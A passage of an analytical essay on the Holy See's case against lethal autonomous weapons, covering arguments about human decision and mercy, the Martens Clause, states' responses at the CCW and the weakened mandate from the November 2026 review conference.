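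Treating the weapon as a tool is awkward for the argument, because it means that whoever launched the weapon did the killing, and so a human being made the decision. The United States takes roughly that view. A Department of Defense paper of March 2026 states that human judgment over the use of force "does not require manual human control of the weapon system", only broader human involvement in how, when, where and why people use it. Craig Hesketh quotes the paper in ICN's *The Neanderthal and the Terminator*, a Catholic commentary hostile to the weapons. Yet Hesketh also treats the machines as tools when he writes that they embody "the brutality of our will".

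The best reply open to the Holy See is that the killing is wrong because nobody decides on it, whatever the nature of the machine. As with the taxi in Arkin's simulation, people have decided about a class of cases, but nobody has considered the particular man who walks into the area. A person who saw him might notice something the description left out, such as that he is carrying a wounded friend. Mauri makes a similar point about mercy, that once the programmed conditions are met, the machine will not break off the attack unless something else it measures changes. On this view, an enemy is owed the possibility that someone will spare him, though not mercy itself. The reply does not depend on belief in God and is compatible with everything Balestrero and Leo say about tools.

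The argument also rules out landmines, which should not trouble the Holy See. It appealed to the "preeminent and inherent value of human dignity" when it joined the treaty against cluster munitions. Artillery is a harder case, because a gunner who shells a trench from 20 kilometres away gives nobody in it much chance of mercy. Even a careful strike by a piloted aircraft may kill a passer-by no one knew was there. If respect requires a decision about each person, much ordinary warfare fails that requirement too. The Holy See might accept that, since it wants to abolish war, but then the argument no longer singles out autonomous weapons.

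A weaker requirement would avoid this result, and the Holy See has used one. Its 2016 working paper counts a machine as under significant human control if a supervisor can at least call off a particular sortie, the operator knows all its possible courses of action well, and its surroundings are "perfectly circumscribed and known". These conditions are strict, but they do not require a person to decide on each death. Pope Leo asked in October 2026 for "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" (Silverman, *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*, 2026), which also falls short of requiring a human decision about every target. Balthasar (2026), in *Why 'human control' over AI-powered killer robots is harder than it sounds*, wants oversight to cover a weapon's whole life and not just the moment of attack. These positions are easier to defend than Tomasi's principle.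 They also leave the Holy See disagreeing with the Pentagon about how much human involvement is enough, whereas Tomasi disagreed about whether a human must decide.

Catholic commentators who wrote around the November 2026 review conference mostly sided with the Holy See. Nass (2026), in *Machines must never decide over life and death*, argues that something without conscience or any understanding of dignity should never hold the power to kill. The open dissent comes from secular military ethics, for example *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2022). *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2019) takes a middle position, accepting that a person who acts on a computer's recommendation can still respect the target. Sharkey's condition about time to think applies here too, since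 an officer who approves 50 names in ten minutes has technically decided on each death but has had an average of only 12 seconds to consider it.

### Is it already against the law?

So far the argument is moral. The Martens Clause might give it legal force, because the clause appears in binding treaties, including the preamble to the CCW. The clause refers to established custom as well as "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

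The Martens Clause, which appeals to humanity and the public conscience, began as a vaguely worded compromise. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, delegates disagreed about how to treat civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. The military powers wanted to be free to execute them, while smaller states, which expected to be occupied, wanted them to count as combatants. Friedrich Martens, the Russian delegate, proposed the clause to settle the dispute. Lawyers have disagreed about its effect ever since. Some treat it as an aid to interpretation, which judges use to confirm a result they could reach anyway or to reject the inference that anything not forbidden by treaty is allowed. Others think it creates obligations of its own.

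Mauri belongs to the second group. He argues that because the Clause already mentions custom, its words about humanity and conscience would be redundant unless they had force of their own, at least where treaties and custom do not apply. In his view, what humanity requires has grown over time, from limiting suffering to protecting human rights and dignity. Lawmakers never wrote down that a human being must decide to kill, because until recently only a human being could. Now that machines make autonomous killing possible, Mauri thinks the principle has become visible and already forbids it without any new treaty.

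The Holy See adopted this argument late. According to Mauri, its delegation first alluded to the Martens Clause in April 2018 and named it that August.

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher had rejected such a use of the Clause in 2013, before Tomasi spoke. Mauri quotes them as saying that it is no "overarching principle" and may at most "address lacunae in the law". They see no gap in the case of autonomous weapons, because the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions already apply. They are right that civilians have legal protection, but none of those rules settles who must make the decision. Mauri can call this a gap only if there ought to be a rule about it. Whether there ought to be one is again the moral question, which the Clause cannot answer.

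Tyler Evans, also writing in 2013, objected that the Clause's appeals to humanity and conscience encourage "sensationalist, fear-mongering rhetoric" meant to persuade the public and impressionable states that a weapon is abhorrent. He has a point, because if public conscience makes law, campaigners have a reason to stir it up and can then cite the result as evidence. But people also had to campaign against slavery, and that did not make their revulsion mistaken. A better question for Mauri is how anyone would measure the public conscience. Human Rights Watch, which relies on the Clause, acknowledged that there was "no consensus" among experts or laypeople, only that many people found the idea shocking.

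Mauri concedes that no rule obliges a soldier to spare a lawful target out of mercy, so Tomasi's appeal to compassion has "at best a moral relevance". He also concedes that no weapon has ever been banned on the basis of the Martens Clause alone. Most of the governments and campaigners who invoke it are arguing for new law, and in the 1996 nuclear weapons case before the International Court of Justice many states denied that it was binding. Mauri acknowledges that a concept of humanity that changes with history can look arbitrary. He hopes that a principled debate at the CCW will overcome these difficulties.

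His most promising argument relies on customary law, which normally requires both consistent behaviour by states and their belief that the law requires it. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese argued that the Clause lets a strong belief make up for limited state practice, and the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a similar view in 2000. But states must still hold that belief. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line", yet in the same statement urged states to negotiate new rules. Mauri replies that one can think an act unlawful and still want a treaty to say so clearly. His position is consistent, but the United States does not support a ban, and a custom is hard to establish when the states most likely to build the weapons oppose it.

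## How did states respond, and did the Holy See influence them?

The states most likely to build autonomous weapons seldom engaged with the argument from dignity. When Tomasi spoke in May 2014, most of them said that it was too early for a treaty or that existing law was enough. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014) records that no country vigorously defended the weapons. Mary Wareham was a committed opponent of the weapons who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, but her summaries of the speeches report the objections in detail. In those summaries, no government answers Tomasi or the Holy See directly.

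### Too early, or already legal

France's delegates said in 2014 that human beings should remain the only ones to decide and that a fully autonomous weapon would be incompatible with this, but they thought it premature to take a definite stand. In 2016 they said that any preventive prohibition "would therefore appear premature", according to the official statements quoted in *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy*. They defined an autonomous weapon as one with no link to the chain of command, and they thought such a weapon would be militarily useless and might never exist.

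France should lose little by giving up a useless weapon, so its main worry was probably how far a ban would extend. Jeangène Vilmer, who had written on the subject for the French foreign ministry's policy planning staff, warns that a loose definition could include weapons that armies already have, such as automatic missile defences.

The United States disputed the way Tomasi described autonomous weapons, on which his argument depends. Its delegates said in 2014 that machines do not make decisions, but only match what their sensors detect against criteria that people have set. They preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from a 2012 Pentagon directive, to "meaningful human control" because it also covers the people who design, test and deploy a weapon. But "appropriate" is no clearer than "meaningful", and a government that judges its own weapons can decide what is appropriate.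 In 2016 the delegates offered a cautious version of Arkin's hope, saying that "in many instances the use of autonomy could enhance respect" for the law of war. One of their examples was a weapon that deactivates itself at the last moment when circumstances change, even if it has lost contact with its operator.

Israel contradicted Tomasi most directly, though without naming him. Its delegates called it "unfounded" to say that autonomous weapons could never reach certain capabilities, and wanted states to judge each system separately. They said an army could confine a weapon to a particular territory or type of target and program it to wait for a human when the situation was unclear. They also suggested that the weapons might be more predictable than soldiers.

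Britain said it had no plans to develop fully autonomous weapons and was committed to meaningful human control. But it thought their use might be lawful where no civilians were present and human oversight was strong. According to Wareham, Russia saw "no need to hurry" in 2014. In 2016, it warned that it might withdraw if the talks became too formal.

India was cautious about a treaty, but some of its arguments were close to Tomasi's. Its delegates said that the weapons would make states readier to use force because only a few would have them, and that it was illogical to expect those few to hold back. They also wanted any controls to avoid widening the technological gap between countries, which was one of Tomasi's concerns in 2015. But India hesitated to endorse meaningful human control and was content to continue the talks on the same terms.

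Some delegates doubted that the ban on blinding lasers, Tomasi's model for early action, was a good precedent. The Czech Republic said that autonomous weapons were "nothing like blinding lasers" and asked whether states knew what they wanted to ban. The objection has some force, because a blinding laser is one kind of device with one purpose, whereas designers can add autonomy to almost any weapon. The French chairman of the meeting instead took the laser ban to show that the CCW had dealt before with weapons not yet in use.

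### The argument from rivals

States also resisted a treaty on the grounds that rivals would build the weapons anyway. The Archeparchy of Pittsburgh's *Push to ban ‘killer robots’ gets a boost from the Vatican*, a 2021 Catholic News Service report, says that the United States, China, Israel, Russia, South Korea and Britain, all leading developers, opposed limits, arguing that they did not want to be "left at a disadvantage".

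Two rivals may both be safer if neither has autonomous weapons, but each may still build them because the worst position is to be the only one without them. Tomasi answered that others copy every new weapon, so the inventor's advantage is temporary. If that is right, a government should compare a few years of superiority with the decades that follow, when its rivals, and perhaps armed groups, also have the weapons. This is a good reason for rivals to agree on a ban, but it gives neither a reason to hold back alone, and a short advantage can be long enough to win a war.

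Robert Latiff, a retired American air force general and a Catholic, told Catholic News Service that a treaty is only worth having if someone can verify compliance, and that this would be almost impossible for AI inside a weapon. He thought existing law was sufficient, but saw some use in an agreement among the leading developers not to spread the technology. *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes* (Morley, 2015) reports that Poland had suggested something similar in April 2015, when it proposed preventing transfers to "undesirable end users".

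Tomasi's forecast that autonomous weapons would be copied supports export controls at least as well as it supports a ban. But export controls would leave the weapons with the rich countries that already had them, and he objected to that inequality too.

### From five states to a majority

Wareham counts five states that called for a ban in May 2014: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. She includes the Holy See although Tomasi had only pointed to the laser protocol and asked for early action. The campaign's count reached 14 in April 2016. Jeangène Vilmer remarked that none of the 14 could build the weapons by itself or would be able to in the foreseeable future, and he expected support to shrink as more countries acquired the technology. Instead it doubled. By October 2019 the campaign counted 30 states, which Mauri lists:

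| Region | States calling for a ban, October 2019 |
|---|---|
| Latin America (15) | Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Mexico, Nicaragua, Panama, Peru, Venezuela |
| Africa (8) | Algeria, Djibouti, Egypt, Ghana, Morocco, Namibia, Uganda, Zimbabwe |
| Asia (5) | China, Iraq, Jordan, Pakistan, Palestine |
| Europe (2) | Austria, the Holy See |

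China was the only major military power among them, and it wanted to ban the use of the weapons but not their development.

Later counts measure support for negotiating rules, which is a weaker commitment. In November 2025 Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a joint paper on behalf of 44 states. These included Germany, Italy and Spain, as well as France, which had called a ban premature nine years earlier. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, found it significant that the group included states with a declared military interest in the weapons. According to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks in March 2026, after a group of African states joined.

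### The review conference of November 2026

The opponents had begun to weaken the text before the conference met. A group of government experts adopted its final report in September, and Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes changes that states including Russia and the United States insisted on. These changes removed references to predictability, the design of the weapons, and ethical considerations.

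As the conference opened on Monday 16 November, Euronews' *Countries to decide future of 'killer robots' at UN conference* (2026) reported that the UN Secretary-General and Pope Leo XIV had both urged stricter rules. Russia blocked the agenda that day in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that the states never formally adopted an agenda and met informally all week.

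The Holy See's paper for the conference is dated Thursday 19 November. In it, the Holy See asked for a "legally binding agreement" and a moratorium on developing the weapons until states had concluded one, according to Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026). The Holy See had already been calling for a moratorium, and one of its diplomats had repeated the demand in February at the Conference on Disarmament, a separate forum in Geneva, according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026). The Holy See also revived its 2021 proposal for an international organisation to oversee artificial intelligence, as InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) reports.

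The agreement would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the Holy See wanted to prohibit weapons that target people, and any others likely to cause "accidental human casualties". This is easier to apply than Tomasi's 2015 test, which depended on whether a weapon could escape control. It would presumably allow a system that shoots down missiles over open sea. But the part about accidents is stricter than the rule of proportionality, because it would prohibit an autonomous weapon aimed only at tanks wherever the army expected to kill a bystander.

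A clear majority had meanwhile backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. Løvold describes how the wording weakened:

| Time | Wording of the proposal |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | All the operative parts in brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
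| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The majority made most of these concessions to win over Russia and the United States. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Russia also objected to the words "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold, who works for an organisation that favours a treaty, holds both countries responsible, though Russia demanded the final deletions.

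The loss of the word "negotiate" from the new mandate may matter less than the headlines suggested, because in 2019 the UN General Assembly told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty. The new mandate is weak because it does not specify whether the instrument will be binding or what it should contain, and any party can still block the result. The work is scheduled for 2027 and 2028.

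### Agenda and wording

The Holy See did not put autonomous weapons on the agenda. Morley traces the debate to the report that Christof Heyns gave the UN's Human Rights Council in May 2013. Six states, including France, Brazil and the United States, then asked the CCW to take up the subject. Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, the French ambassador, chaired both the meeting that agreed to do so on 15 November 2013 and the first expert talks. Tomasi first spoke on the subject only the day before the decision. By Wareham's list, 32 states had spoken publicly about it before that day.

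The main phrases of the debate also came from people other than Tomasi. Wareham credits "meaningful human control" to Article 36, a British campaign group, which had made it a central message of the campaign before the May 2014 meeting. Tomasi's "meaningful human intervention" seems to echo it. On the morning of his main speech, before he spoke, Ecuador praised the laser protocol as a model and Pakistan warned of an "accountability vacuum". Brazil also spoke before him and called the Martens Clause a "keystone" of the law of war, four years before the Holy See named the clause at the CCW.

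The Holy See has a better claim to have kept ethics in the discussion. Dominique Lambert, who later wrote the main essays in the collection on the Holy See's position, was one of the two speakers in the ethics session of May 2014. In 2021 the Holy See gave the CCW a paper on turning ethical concerns into rules, and in 2024 its delegates told the experts that a growing public conscience "cannot be ignored". But Brazil, Switzerland, Canada, the Netherlands and New Zealand had also stressed ethics in 2014, according to Just Security's *Governments Conclude First (Ever) Debate on Autonomous Weapons*. The experts' final report of 2026 left out the reference to ethical considerations.

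### Did Catholic countries follow?

The list of 30 states that supported a ban in 2019 is weak evidence of the Holy See's influence. Half of them are Latin American, and most of those have Catholic majorities. But the list omits Italy, Spain, Portugal, Poland, Ireland and the Philippines, and includes eight countries with Muslim majorities. It also includes Cuba, whose government was very unlikely to be following Rome. Latin American states had agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of their region, so they had their own tradition of disarmament, and few of them had any prospect of building autonomous weapons.

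Italy, Spain, Portugal and Ireland, all historically Catholic, joined the 2025 paper, but so did Sweden, Norway and Thailand, and the Holy See is not among the 44 states named on it. Better evidence of influence would be a government that changed its position after talking to the Holy See and gave that as a reason. Diplomats rarely explain their decisions this way, so some influence may have left no public trace.

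The favourable assessments come mainly from the Holy See's allies. Jonathan Frerichs, who represented the Catholic peace movement Pax Christi International at the UN, said in 2021 that "the Holy See has said it as well as anybody", which praises its eloquence more than its results. Mauri, who served in its delegation, expresses a hope about the future, writing that the Holy See is "perfectly situated" to lead other states towards a better understanding of humanity in war. An independent study based on interviews with other delegations would be stronger evidence than either opinion.

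Outside observers who reported on the early talks said little about the Holy See. Just Security's account of the May 2014 meeting names 25 states but not the Holy See. In 2015, Morley mentioned it as one of a "small group" that still wanted a ban.

The Holy See has not obtained the treaty it wanted. *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (Zengarini, 2021) reports that it had already expressed disappointment at the slow progress in 2021. By 2026 most states also wanted binding rules, but many other governments and campaigners had pushed for them too, and the countries blocking a treaty did not give in to any of them.

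### The cluster munitions treaty

The Holy See had more success with cluster munitions, where no single state had a veto. Norway started talks on a ban outside the CCW in 2007, after the CCW's parties had failed to agree on one, and the Holy See belonged to the small core group of states that steered the talks. It ratified the resulting treaty on 3 December 2008, the day it opened for signature. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have not joined, and both Russia and Ukraine have fired cluster munitions since 2022.

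Campaigners against cluster munitions could also point to decades of civilian casualties. A similar campaign against autonomous weapons would be more difficult because it is often hard to prove that a machine chose the target.

Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the states most committed to a treaty are increasingly prepared to pursue one outside the CCW. He thinks their decision depends on whether the 2027 and 2028 talks produce anything. Russia could not keep the word "negotiate" out of a process it had not joined, but the resulting treaty would not bind it.
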